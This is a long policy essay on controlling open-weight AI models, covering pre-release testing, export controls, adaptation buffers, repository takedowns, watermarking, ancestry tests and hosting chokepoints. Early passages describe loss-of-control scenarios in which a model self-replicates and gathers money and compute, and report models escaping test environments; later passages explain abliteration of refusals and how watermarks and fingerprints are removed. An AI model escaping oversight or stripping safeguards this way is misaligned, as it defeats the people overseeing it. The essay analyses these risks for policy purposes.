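The proposals so far mostly address people who misuse a model. Another risk is that a model acts against the wishes of the people running it, which researchers call loss of control. Precautions such as monitoring a model's actions and limiting its access to other computers depend on an operator who wants to stay in control, and anyone can run an open-weight model without these precautions. If such a model could work unaided for long periods, obtain money and computing power, and copy itself to new machines, one careless or malicious person could set it running, and the developer could not stop it.

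If a dangerous model were released, somebody would probably try to use it to do harm. In April 2023 an anonymous programmer built an AI agent called ChaosGPT and told it to destroy humanity. It did no serious harm, and OpenAI could have cut it off because it relied on OpenAI's hosted models. In *AI #179 Part 2* (August 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz observed that an open-weight model cannot have a kill switch, and that a proposed rule exempted open models for that reason.

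Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list of risks that open release increases because they find no substantial evidence that it belongs there, and they promise to add it if evidence appears. Known incidents somewhat support their caution. The models that attacked Hugging Face were closed, as was Muse Spark 1.1. Kimi K3 also escaped from a test environment, according to MacCarthy, but it didn't break into anyone else's systems.

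These incidents cannot settle the matter, though, because the argument could hold even if open models escaped no more often than hosted ones. After an escape, the developer of a hosted model could switch it off, which the developer of an open model could not do. A stronger reason for doubt is that a model as large as K3 would have to find dozens of data-centre chips for every efficient copy of itself, and the chips' owners might notice. This would be less of an obstacle for a smaller model with the same abilities.

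Some opponents of early testing would test agents instead of weights. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* argued that a model in a repository has only "possibilities", while an agent with passwords and network access can act. It therefore favored testing high-risk systems as people run them. This makes sense for a bank or a power company, which a regulator can inspect. But someone who wants to release an uncontrolled agent will not submit it for testing, so a regulator's last chance to examine anything is when the model is still only weights.

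### Where the approach could fail

Stopping a model before release requires a government that has authority over its developer and is willing to use it. According to Cheung and Wang, the United States currently has no legal tool for controlling model weights. A rule issued in January 2025 would have required export licences for the weights of advanced closed models, but it did not cover published weights, so it would not have stopped anyone from publishing a model. The government withdrew the rule two days before it was due to take effect.

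China has authority over its own developers. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that officials had discussed new export limits with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai by early July. Huang Li goes further than most scholars who favour tiered rules and wants to bar developers from publishing any model that could help make biological or chemical weapons or find flaws in computer systems. Neither proposal is law yet, and a ban on models that can find flaws could cover almost any strong programming model, since programmers use the same skill to repair software.

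Beijing may also disagree with other governments about which models are dangerous. A senior Z.ai engineer told Cheung and Wang that publishing the weights of China's best models changes little, because few people have the computing power to threaten China's security with them, and the United States already has stronger models. Reviewers who reasoned this way could approve a model capable of harming a foreign hospital.

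Testers also have to be able to detect the danger before release, and some abilities emerge only later. In early 2025 researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5, an open-weight model released the previous autumn, on just 1,000 worked examples and turned it into a reasoning model, which solves problems through long chains of intermediate steps. Testers could hardly have measured that ability before anyone knew the method, so a model can pass an honest test and become dangerous a year later.

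Many developers do not test their models thoroughly. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models and found that only one met all four of its proposed testing standards, while most met none. Technical staff at the UK AI Security Institute consider audits with full access to a model among the most important techniques for judging its risk before release.

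Finally, the approach works only if every capable developer withholds dangerous models. If each of three developers independently has a 90% chance of withholding a dangerous model, the chance that all three do so is 73%. With ten developers it falls to 35%. A binding rule could raise these odds, but when restraint is voluntary, developers are influenced by what the others do. In July 2025 OpenAI delayed gpt-oss, an open-weight model, for more safety tests, which included training the model to perform malicious tasks. It released gpt-oss after concluding that it was not substantially more dangerous than existing models. Within weeks DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests, according to *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel.

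OpenAI and Thinking Machines both judged their models against what was already available. This is a sensible way to measure the risk that one release adds, but a single reckless release then makes the next developer's model look acceptable. Tse and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can accumulate this way, and want developers to review the total periodically.

Toh and Jain admit that weights leak and that some developers will publish them regardless. They therefore expect tiers to make the spread of frontier models rarer and more expensive, but not to end it.

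## The case for imperfect controls that buy time

A government that cannot stop a dangerous model from spreading may still be able to slow its spread or reduce how many people use it for harm. Supporters of imperfect controls think this is worth doing if hospitals, software companies and health agencies use the delay to protect themselves. They accept most of the rainwater objection's points about leaks, and few expect a control to hold for long.

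### Harms that add up and harms that need one success

How much an imperfect control achieves depends on the kind of harm. It does more against fraud, where losses add up across many victims, than against an engineered pandemic, which might take only one successful attempt.

Suppose a thousand people want to use a certain model for an attack, and together they would succeed once a year on average. A control stops 80% of them. If all thousand are equally able, the expected number of successes falls from 1 to 0.2 a year. But the 200 who get past the control are probably more skilled than the rest. If they would have accounted for 70% of the successes, making each of them about nine times as dangerous as each person the control stopped, the expected number falls only to 0.7 a year.

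For fraud, the expected number of successes is a fair measure of the harm, so this control removes 30% to 80% of that harm in each year it works. For a pandemic, the important figure is the chance that at least one attack succeeds. If successful attacks occur independently at an average rate of *r* a year, the chance of at least one in *t* years is 1 − e⁻ʳᵗ.

| Invented case | Expected successes a year | Chance of at least one in a year | Chance of at least one in ten years |
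|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 1 | 63% | more than 99.9% |
| Control stops 80%, all equally able | 0.2 | 18% | 86% |
| Control stops 80%, the rest carry 70% of the danger | 0.7 | 50% | more than 99.9% |

Over one year, the control helps against both harms. Over ten years, it still prevents three to eight of the ten expected frauds, but a pandemic remains likely even in the better case. A partial control is therefore worth having against fraud even if nobody develops other defences, but against a pandemic it is useful mainly because it gives people time to develop vaccines or other protections that lower the danger.

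Hacking includes both kinds of harm. Ransomware attacks on small businesses add up much as fraud does, whereas one attack on a power grid could endanger a whole region. The example also assumes that the people the control stops cannot find an equally good model, and the 80% figure will fall once they can.

### Amodei's three proposals

Amodei's July 2026 statement for Anthropic is the best-known argument for controls well short of a ban. He rejected a ban on Chinese open-weight models because it would address neither of the two dangers that worry him most.

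Amodei's main fear is that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, will build stronger AI than the United States has and use it for permanent military superiority or severe repression at home. This danger doesn't depend on whether developers publish the weights. He suggested that the most dangerous model might be one that a company trains in secret and gives only to China's army and security ministry.

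His second fear is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will have serious alignment problems, meaning that they pursue aims their developers did not intend. He thinks open weights may increase this risk, but a ban on their use by American businesses would miss the likely attackers. He proposed three other measures:

- **Chips.** The United States should stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and act against smuggling. China can make only a limited number of advanced chips itself, and more computing power generally produces a stronger model. Amodei concludes that China cannot overtake the United States without American chips.
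- **Distillation.** Governments should act against industrial-scale distillation, which takes far less computing power than training a model from scratch and so partly makes up for a shortage of chips. Amodei believes that it can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of American ones, but not past them.
- **Testing.** Developers should have to test every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Weaker models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt.

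The first two measures buy time, and the third could stop a dangerous model before release. Amodei offers the chip controls mainly as an answer to his first fear. They help with the second only indirectly, by slowing developers beyond the reach of American law. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepted that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing power, but noted that DeepSeek still produced highly competitive models.

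Amodei also has a commercial interest. Anthropic has accused Alibaba's Qwen laboratory of using 25,000 fake accounts to collect 29 million exchanges with Claude, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei says the company has never called for banning open-weight* (2026). The article said distillation had injured Anthropic's business more directly than any other company's. Limits on chips and distillation would hold back its Chinese competitors. Even so, his position is narrower than his critics claimed. He agreed with the Nvidia letter that open weights strengthen competition and give customers more control.

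The testing proposal depends on China's cooperation. Amodei wrote that testing would have to be global to be effective, and he thought Beijing might agree to limited cooperation because biological weapons threaten China too. Official Chinese statements give this some support. In a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping listed four views on international AI development, of which the first was about openness and the second about "security and controllability", as Graham Webster explained in Tech Policy Press. A Chinese regulation on generative AI likewise commits the state to emphasizing development and security equally.

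Brookings, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have also run an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. Members of both delegations have written about whether their countries could coordinate against misuse by non-state groups. None of this commits China to testing its models, and until China makes that commitment, Amodei's third measure would leave out most of the leading open-weight developers.

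### Choosing the right chokepoint

Joe Khawam makes a similar case about export controls in general. He is a lawyer who advised the US State Department on sanctions and export controls, according to his Just Security biography. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work after developers publish weights, but "only at the right chokepoints". A chokepoint is a step that many users must pass through and few parties control.

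Khawam opens with the June 2026 order that barred foreigners from using Fable 5. Anthropic switched Fable 5 off for everyone because it could not check each user's nationality in real time, and the model stayed offline for 18 days, according to the R Street Institute.

One company can close a hosted model within hours, which makes it look like an excellent chokepoint. In this case, however, the company could not separate the users the government wanted to stop from everyone else. Users also had alternatives. Lawfare reported that Sakana AI promoted its Fugu Ultra system as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", and that the American defence contractor Palantir advised customers around the world to use open-weight models. The order to restrict access to a monitored model may therefore have encouraged people to adopt models that nobody can monitor.

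Nuclear weapons are a more successful example. According to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, controls on them were at least somewhat enforceable because the weapons depend on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck. Enforcement still required international inspectors, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation.

Published weights have no such bottleneck, and export law was not designed for them. Kolja Brockmann of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, explains that export controls generally exempt software in the public domain. Controls cover some unlisted software if it is going to a nuclear, chemical or biological weapons programme, but officials first have to discover the transfer. A file sent over the internet is much harder to detect than a crate crossing a border, so officials rely on methods such as audits that use digital forensics.

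Chips are much closer to uranium. They are physical goods, few companies can make the best ones, and those companies need specialised machines that few others can build. Michael Schiffer, a sceptic of export controls, grants in Just Security that they still impose meaningful costs and delays in chipmaking equipment. He thinks they "may buy time" but can no longer determine which country leads in AI.

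How much time imperfect controls buy also depends on enforcement. *Recursive Self-Denial*, published by Rhodium Group in December 2026, described American policy as divided between bargaining with China over technology and strictly enforcing the controls on chips and computing power. Rhodium Group considered a path between the two more likely than either.

Some useful chokepoints are outside AI. Someone who uses a model to learn how to make a virus still has to obtain the materials, and may need to order DNA from a company that makes it. Governments can require these companies to check what customers order. Such checks work whichever model the customer used, even after its weights have spread.

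### Adaptation buffers

Researchers call measures of this kind adaptation. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the path to harm into five steps: a developer creates a capability, the capability spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the attempt succeeds, and the success causes wider damage. Controls on models act on the first two steps and adaptation on the last three.

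Their example is a criminal who uses AI to write convincing emails that trick an arms manufacturer's staff into giving away access to secret files. The company can make the attempt harder by hiding its staff's names and contact details. It can make success less likely by training staff to recognise such emails and letting very few people open the files. It can limit the damage, for instance by placing false documents among the real ones beforehand so that a buyer cannot trust what the thief sells. For attacks on power grids, equivalent precautions include backup generators in hospitals and practice at restarting the grid.

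Bernardi and colleagues think adaptation is necessary because controls on models weaken as training gets cheaper. In 2020, the computing used to train OpenAI's GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more. Two years later, Mosaic said it could offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3. A rule fixed at GPT-3's level would have covered more and more small organisations, and perhaps eventually individuals, which Bernardi and colleagues think would be impractical and undesirable.

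The AI policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), turned this into an argument about timing by distinguishing controls on the frontier from controls on a fixed capability. A government that wants to limit how many companies can train the best models can monitor the largest data centres, because those models keep needing more computing power. Stopping novices from making smallpox requires keeping a fixed level of AI capability out of reach permanently, even as the cost of reproducing it keeps falling.

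Toner illustrates the problem by imagining nuclear weapons that need less and less uranium. At first, inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants. Eventually the traces of uranium in ordinary soil would be enough for a bomb, and inspectors would have to watch everyone with a large plot of land. She thinks an indefinite effort to keep dangerous AI from spreading would likewise become more invasive and less effective every year. By her estimate, a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later.

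By this reasoning, Amodei's chip controls could keep China behind the United States for as long as the best models need enormous data centres. But they can only delay a terrorist who needs a fixed level of biological skill, because a cheap model will eventually provide it.

Toner still thinks delay can be useful. She uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when a frontier model gains a dangerous ability and when that ability becomes widely available. During that time, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. Developers and governments can lengthen the buffer by delaying wide release or by forecasting dangerous abilities earlier. For example, some AI companies run trials that measure how much a model helps people trying to make biological weapons.

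If defenders need *d* months to prepare and the buffer lasts *b* months, they are exposed for *d* − *b* months, or not at all if *b* is larger. Suppose, in another invented example, that electricity companies need 18 months to secure their systems and that open models will have the relevant hacking skill six months after the first warning, which leaves the companies exposed for a year. A control that delays the open models by six months would halve the exposure, as would a warning that comes six months earlier. If attackers succeed once a year on average, the chance of at least one successful attack during the exposed period would fall from 63% to 39%.

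Toner suggests using the time to teach operators of critical infrastructure about the coming attacks, and to build the best models' capabilities into common security software before attackers have similar models. For biological threats, she lists DNA screening, broad-spectrum antiviral drugs, stockpiles of protective equipment and better disease monitoring. She offers all of these only as examples, since she is not an expert in either field. Anthropic tried to use a buffer in this way with Project Glasswing, its restricted release of Mythos.

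A buffer of several months is more useful for software than for biology. A company can often repair a known flaw within days or weeks, although installing the repair everywhere takes longer. Defences against a new virus take far longer, as Amodei points out, citing Operation Warp Speed, the American COVID-19 vaccine programme. Buying time is therefore least adequate for engineered pandemics, where partial controls also help least. Defenders would have to start work long before any model had the dangerous ability.

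Toner warns that even urgent preparation may fail. Someone could discover a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would end the buffer without warning. Several new threats could also arrive together. She also limits her argument to misuse. Societies have often adapted to criminals' use of new tools, but they have no experience with machines more capable than people, so she is much less confident that adaptation would help against loss of control.

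### Whether defenders use the time

Defenders may also waste whatever time a control buys. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues that restricting access diverts money and attention from repairing software and strengthening networks. While Washington was tightening control of Mythos and Fable, the administration proposed cutting $700 million from the 2027 budget of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect American networks. Mythos could find flaws, but people still had to fix them, and they were already struggling to keep up with flaws others had reported.

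Other fields also give reason for pessimism. Bernardi and colleagues note that governments took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood. A control can also directly weaken defence. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025) argue in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* that American rules against the spread of biological weapons may be increasing the risk of such weapons, so Khawam is not an uncritical supporter of export controls.

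In the electricity example, the delay is wasted if the companies hear that open models will arrive six months later and respond by starting work six months later. They are still exposed for a year, so the same number of attacks happens later.

Supporters of controls can answer that the Stimson Center has not shown that the restrictions caused the budget cut. Requiring a licence for a model probably costs the government very little compared with $700 million, and an administration that lifted every restriction could still cut the agency's budget. The claim about attention is more plausible, since senior officials can deal with only so many problems at once. But dropping the control would not make the electricity companies work faster, unless an early wave of attacks frightened them into it. If they kept to their original schedule, they would be exposed for twelve months instead of six.

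The objection is also weaker when applied to harms that accumulate over time. A control that keeps some fraudsters from using a model prevents losses every month, whether or not banks improve their defences. The objection is strongest when applied to catastrophic attacks, because if nobody uses the delay to prepare, the control may only postpone the disaster.

The two sides partly agree. The Stimson Center concedes that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos and objects mainly to restriction as a long-term policy. Bernardi and colleagues recommend staged release because it gives society more time to adapt, and they want governments to fund that adaptation and measure whether it works. A control based on these views would give defenders access first and fund the necessary repairs.

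American policy in mid-2026 did this only in part. An executive order of 2 June provided for federal screening of selected frontier models for up to 30 days before release. It also called for wider access to AI security tools, but the Stimson Center found its instructions on cybersecurity vague. Thirty days is enough time to fix some important software, with enough staff, but far too short to prepare a vaccine.

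## What can be blocked or monitored after weights are published

Once a developer has published a model's weights, any further delay in their spread depends on the companies that store copies, sell access to the model or rent out the machines that run it. Most of these companies can turn users away, and some can see what users do. The table covers the stages from a model's first upload to its arrival on a private computer.

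| Where the model is | Who can refuse a user | What they can see | What they miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repository, such as Hugging Face | The repository | Uploads, labels, download counts | Anything users do with the file after downloading it |
| Peer-to-peer network | Sites that list the links | Internet addresses of people sharing the file | People who disguise their address, and all later use |
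| Managed host, which sells answers | The host | Requests and answers | Customers who go to another host |
| Rented machine | The cloud company | The customer's account, payment, chips and hours | Usually the model and the requests |
| Privately owned machine | The seller of the hardware | The sale | Everything after the sale |

Meta's first LLaMA model went most of the way down this list in less than three weeks.

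### The LLaMA leak

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023, in four sizes from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. It gave the weights to researchers it approved, under a licence that ruled out commercial use. On 3 March a user of the message board 4chan posted a link to a copy on BitTorrent, a system in which people download pieces of a file from one another instead of from a central server. Somebody then suggested on Meta's own GitHub page that the company add the link to its download instructions.

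Meta sent takedown requests to sites including GitHub and Hugging Face, which could delete the copies they stored but not those shared through the torrent. On 10 March the programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, a program that ran the smallest LLaMA on a MacBook. It quantised the weights from 16 bits to 4, which shrank them from about 13 gigabytes to about 4. Three days later a Stanford team announced Alpaca, a version of the same model that it had fine-tuned, for less than $600, to follow instructions. Stanford soon took its public demonstration offline, partly because of safety concerns, but it had already published the training data and code, which other people used to rebuild the model.

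Meta had a list of the people it had approved, but it never publicly identified the source of the leak. If it had sent each applicant slightly different weights, it might have traced the leaked file to one of them, although two applicants could have found the marks by comparing their copies. Marking copies this way only works while a developer chooses the recipients, because in a public release everyone downloads the same file.

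The licence probably achieved more than the takedowns. Many companies did not want to build products on weights they had no right to use, and in the spring of 2023 MosaicML and others trained models from scratch that businesses could use legally. The restriction kept many companies away from a model that anyone could download. This lasted about four months, until Meta published Llama 2 in July under a licence that allowed most commercial use. The original restriction had little visible effect on hobbyists, and presumably none on anyone planning a crime.

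### Removal by repositories

Hugging Face is the best-known repository for open weights. Chinese models made up 41% of its downloads in August 2026 (Stan 2026, *Hugging Face CEO*), so its decisions matter to many users of those models. However, downloads are a poor measure of the number of users because automated systems often fetch the same file repeatedly.

Hugging Face can delete a model, block its downloads, or make users accept conditions before they get the files. According to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the company's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. The company sometimes uses these powers. In June 2022 it blocked downloads of GPT-4chan, which the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher had trained on posts from 4chan's politics board, but people who already had the weights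 shared them elsewhere. In early October 2026 it took down a version of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 that was advertised as "abliterated for offensive cyber". Abliteration removes the small part of a model's internal machinery that makes it refuse requests.

The uploader, who used the name Audnai, kept another abliterated GLM-5.3 on the site. That model's name did not mention attacks, and Audnai claimed that it refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's question about why it had removed one model and left others, some of which also advertised offensive uses. In July the site had hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their safeguards removed. A model without safeguards is not necessarily designed for attacks, so it is unclear whether the policy prohibits most of these models, and an uploader can make another model's status just as unclear by giving it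 a blander name.

Enforcement has been weak even where the harm is obvious. In July 2026, a European watchdog tested nine of the top image tools on Hugging Face and found that seven would undress a woman in response to a plain prompt (Stan, 2026, *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*). Only 3% of the tools had any moderation.

Hugging Face could reasonably answer that it cannot test everything people upload. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists evaluating thousands of models as an unsolved problem. The models differ in design, new ones arrive constantly, and a thorough test would include fine-tuning each one, which takes a lot of computing power. But this does not explain why models that openly advertise a prohibited use stay online, since searching model titles would find them.

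Users can also move a removed model to another site, or put it back on the same one. In 2025 payment companies pressed Civitai, a site for image models, to drop models that imitate real people, and users moved thousands of them to Hugging Face. When the company Runway deleted its own page for the image model Stable Diffusion 1.5 in August 2024, other users soon uploaded copies. An American order requiring Hugging Face to remove a model would not remove any copies on ModelScope, a Chinese repository.

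Removing a model from a repository can still reduce casual use. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could strip a model's safeguards themselves, but that this is very different from offering the result to everyone. Tse and colleagues make the same distinction when they sort potential attackers by skill. If repositories quickly removed the versions that skilled people alter and post, ordinary users would have to find them elsewhere or learn to make their own. Few people have studied how use changes after a removal, so it is hard to say how many would give up.

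### Copies outside the repositories

Removing a popular model can keep it from spreading only if it happens very soon after release. At 4 bits each, K3's 2.8 trillion weights take up 1.4 terabytes, which a connection of 1 gigabit per second could download in a little over three hours. The table compares K3 with a model of 27 billion parameters, a common size for people to run at home.

| | Kimi K3 | 27-billion-parameter model |
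|---|---|---|
| Size at 4 bits per weight | 1.4 terabytes | 13.5 gigabytes |
| Download at 1 gigabit per second | 3 hours 7 minutes | under 2 minutes |
| Download at 100 megabits per second | 31 hours | 18 minutes |

K3's actual download is slightly larger, at 1.56 terabytes, partly because 4-bit formats also store scaling factors. It takes about three and a half hours on the faster line, so some people would already have the weights even if the repository reversed its decision the same evening.

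People who have the file can then share it peer to peer. Pirate Face's *Turn AI into torrents that live forever* advertises a mirror of Hugging Face that nobody can ban, but its own list of trending models shows only one to nine people offering each file, with just one for a 765-gigabyte DeepSeek model. The numbers may be low because the files are still on Hugging Face, where downloading is easier. LLaMA's history suggests that volunteers would appear if a famous model were in danger of disappearing. But an obscure altered version may disappear for good if its only host deletes it and its one sharer goes offline.

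Peer-to-peer networks are easier to monitor than to shut down. Anyone can join a torrent and record the internet addresses of the other participants, as copyright owners have done for two decades. The addresses reveal who is downloading a file, except for people who hide theirs with a VPN. They don't reveal what anyone plans to do with the file, so a list of addresses would be of little use to the police if thousands of researchers and hobbyists were also downloading the model.

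Repositories could automatically reject exact copies of a file they have removed. Software calculates a short code, called a hash, from each file's contents, and identical files have the same hash. But changing a single weight or converting the model to another format changes the hash, so finding altered copies requires examining the model itself.

### Watermarks and fingerprints

A watermark is a hidden signal in a model or its output. The kinds differ a good deal in what they can reveal.

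One common method marks the text that a model writes. Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Before each token, the software uses the preceding text and a secret key to sort the vocabulary at random into a "green" list and a "red" one, then makes the green tokens slightly more likely. A reader notices nothing, but someone with the key can count the green tokens. If a fraction *γ* of the vocabulary is green and *G* of a text's *T* tokens are green, the test statistic is

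*z* = (*G* − *γT*) / √(*γ*(1 − *γ*)*T*)

Suppose half of the vocabulary is green. An unmarked text of 200 tokens should contain about 100 green ones. If a text of that length contains 140, *z* is about 5.7, a score that fewer than one in ten million unmarked texts would reach by chance.

A host can apply this method to everything its model writes. With open weights, the sorting happens in the software that runs the model, and Casper and colleagues point out that users can turn it off. Developers can instead train the weights to produce marked text. These marks last longer, but tests have found that they can become undetectable after quantisation, fine-tuning, merging (combining the weights of two or more models) or pruning (deleting some weights). Many users make these changes for ordinary reasons and may erase a mark without knowing it was there.

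Even a durable text watermark would help with only some kinds of misuse. A platform could use it to find machine-written spam or fake reviews. But someone who asks a model how to grow a virus keeps the answer private, so nobody else can check it for a watermark.

Fingerprints identify the model instead of its text. A developer can train a model to give a particular odd reply to a secret prompt. An investigator who suspects that a company is selling a renamed copy can then send the prompt through the company's API, without seeing any weights. The fingerprint fails if further training removes the trained reply or if the prompt leaks, since a seller can then block it. Other fingerprints are patterns of small changes spread across the weights, which an investigator can find only by examining the weights file.

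Researchers can also trace a model's ancestry when its developer hasn't added an identifying mark. Training starts from random numbers, so two models trained separately end up with unrelated weights, while a fine-tuned copy's weights stay similar to those of its parent. Statistical tests can detect this similarity, and testing one pair of models takes little compute. But Casper and colleagues estimate that charting a whole platform such as Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons.

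A regulator might need to track only the public descendants of a few dangerous models, which looks much more practical than tracking everything. If users upload 5,000 models a day, comparing each with 1,000 well-known models would take 5 million tests, but comparing each with a dozen restricted models would take only 60,000. These tests would also stop uploaders from evading a repository's rules by renaming a model to hide its origin.

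Casper and colleagues report that current ancestry tests handle merged models badly and largely ignore distilled models, which do not inherit the stronger model's weights. Most of the tests were also designed on the assumption that nobody would try to defeat them. Tse and colleagues agree that people can defeat tracing with some effort, but they expect tracing to make anonymous misuse harder and to help investigators after an incident.

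Few developers seem to have tried marking their open models with watermarks, fingerprints or similar methods. Casper and colleagues found no mention of such methods in the documentation of 16 prominent open models and model families, including Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss. Some developers may use them without announcing it, since a secret mark is harder to remove, but repositories and regulators can't check for a mark that only its developer knows about.

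A related problem is that people who alter a model and upload the result do not reliably copy the developer's written restrictions on its use, as Tse and colleagues report. A user who downloads a model derived from one of these altered versions may never learn that the original developer had prohibited anything.

### Hosts and cloud companies

Running K3 quickly takes a lot of expensive memory. The model contains sets of 896 small networks called experts and uses 16 of them for any one piece of text, according to Moonshot's Kimi blog. This reduces calculation but not memory use, because the next piece of text may need different experts, so all of them have to stay loaded in memory.

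*Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) gives the figures needed to estimate the cost of hardware to run a model. Nvidia's H200 accelerator has 141 gigabytes of memory and cost about $32,000 in early 2025, and running a model takes about 20% more memory than its weights alone.

| | Memory needed | H200 accelerators | Cost of the accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| K3, weights only, at exactly 4 bits | 1.4 terabytes | 10 | $320,000 |
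| K3, actual file plus 20% | 1.87 terabytes | 14 | $448,000 |
| 27-billion-parameter model plus 20% | 16 gigabytes | none, a good laptop is enough | – |

Servers usually hold eight accelerators, so a buyer would probably need two servers with 16 accelerators in total, at a cost of more than $500,000. 张 (2026), in *月之暗面宣称Kimi K3是“每人可用”的大模型，实则最低入场券200万*, put the minimum at 2 million yuan, a little under $300,000. Moonshot recommends 64 accelerators for serving many customers efficiently. The newer version, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, also has 2.8 trillion parameters, so the hardware requirement remains.

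Most people who want to use K3 will therefore pay someone else to run it, which creates a chokepoint that a 27-billion-parameter model does not have. How well the chokepoint works depends on whether the customer buys the model's answers or rents a machine to run it on.

A managed host can read every request, as the developer of a closed model can. TechNode's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry* (2026) reports that Microsoft's cloud customers could reach K3 through a host called Fireworks three days after Moonshot published the weights. A government could order Microsoft and Fireworks, both American companies, to block or monitor this route. But several other companies offered K3 within hours of its release, and Huawei announced the same day that its chips could run the model, so customers would still have options outside American control.

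Monitoring by hosts has limits even when every host takes part. Suppose a host has a million customers, 100 of whom are planning attacks, and its software flags 90% of the attackers and 1% of everyone else. The software would flag about 10,000 customers, and more than 99% of them would be innocent. The host can use this list to decide whose requests to examine more closely, but cutting off everyone on it would drive away many honest customers. Security staff would be especially likely to be cut off, because they submit real attack code when they investigate break-ins.

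A customer who rents a machine and installs K3 is much harder to monitor. The cloud company can see the customer's account, payment details, number of chips and hours of use. But cloud companies generally promise not to look at customers' data, and some offer machines that encrypt their memory so the company can't read it. Tse and colleagues see customer checks and usage monitoring by repositories and deployers as the main controls left after release, but for a rented machine this mostly means checking who the customer is.

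Identity checks work well against people on a sanctions list who use their own names, but less well against people who use somebody else's. Anthropic had a strong motive to check, yet it says Alibaba's laboratory gained access with 25,000 fake accounts. In December 2024, Microsoft sued a group that had used stolen customer credentials to enter its hosted OpenAI service and sold access to people who made harmful images. The accounts belonged to real, verified customers, so a stricter check at sign-up would not have helped. Microsoft found the group by noticing how it used the service, which would have been much harder if the group had been running an open model on a rented machine.

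Cloud companies can't learn much from the size of a rental either. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report those who train large models that could help with cyberattacks. It had not finished the rule when the administration changed a year later. Training a frontier model takes thousands of accelerators for weeks or months, which is hard for a cloud company to miss. Running K3 for one group of users takes about 16, which looks like any medium-sized business job. At $3 an hour each, they would cost about $8,000 a week. A rule designed to catch training would miss a rental this small, and making it strict enough to include one would also cover a large part of the ordinary cloud business.

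Customer checks can still make misuse riskier for the criminal. Someone who rents 16 accelerators leaves payment records and login addresses that investigators can request after an attack. Someone who uses stolen credentials leaves fewer records, but has to expect the account's owner to notice the bill.

### Bans on business use

A government can also forbid companies to use certain models. It could enforce the ban through audits, terms in government contracts, reports from employees and the records of hosting companies, whose bills name the models each customer used. Large companies would mostly comply, as they did with LLaMA's licence, because a fine or a lost contract would cost them more than switching to another model. Small firms that run a model on their own machines would be much harder to find.

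A ban has to define which models it covers, which is difficult. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity published R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had trained further to remove Chinese government censorship. A ban on models published by Chinese companies would miss it, although DeepSeek did nearly all of the work behind its weights. DeepSeek itself published a smaller model made by training Meta's Llama on R1's answers, so a model with American weights gained some of its abilities from a Chinese one. Ancestry tests could show that R1 1776 descends from R1, but they would trace the smaller model to Meta.

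The bans on DeepSeek in early 2025 mostly targeted its app. Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data in January, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores. Texas and Australia barred it from government devices. These measures addressed a real danger, since the app sent users' data to China. They did not affect the weights, which Italians could still download from Hugging Face or use through another company's servers. The bans were therefore a good way to protect data, but they would have achieved almost nothing for a government worried about what the model could do.

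Business bans are therefore most useful against risks that businesses create, such as feeding customers' records to an insecure model or installing a model with hidden flaws in a power station. They hinder criminals only indirectly. If fewer companies want K3, fewer hosts will find it worth offering, and people who rely on hosts will have fewer to choose from.

### Models on private machines

Solaiman and colleagues write that models on a user's own hardware are hard or impossible to monitor. This applies to nearly everyone who uses a small model. The developer's release of Qwen3.8-27B takes up 56 gigabytes, but someone has already posted a compressed copy of 12 gigabytes. Once a user has downloaded that copy, a laptop can run it without an internet connection, and no company has a reason to ask what it is for.

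Large models also depend less on data centres than you would expect from the price of accelerators. Ordinary computer memory is slower but much cheaper, and a server with 2 terabytes of it can hold K3. K3 uses 104 billion weights for each token it writes, so the server has to read 52 gigabytes per token at 4 bits each. A modern server processor with twelve memory channels reads about 460 gigabytes a second, so it could write at most nine tokens a second. At that speed, an answer of a few hundred words takes about a minute. If an AI agent wrote a million tokens while attacking a network, writing them would take about 32 hours.

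A patient user with a list of questions could therefore avoid hosting controls for far less than $500,000, but someone who wanted to run many attacks at once could not. Hosting controls would do more against large-scale hacking than against a person seeking advice about a pathogen, who may need only a few good answers.

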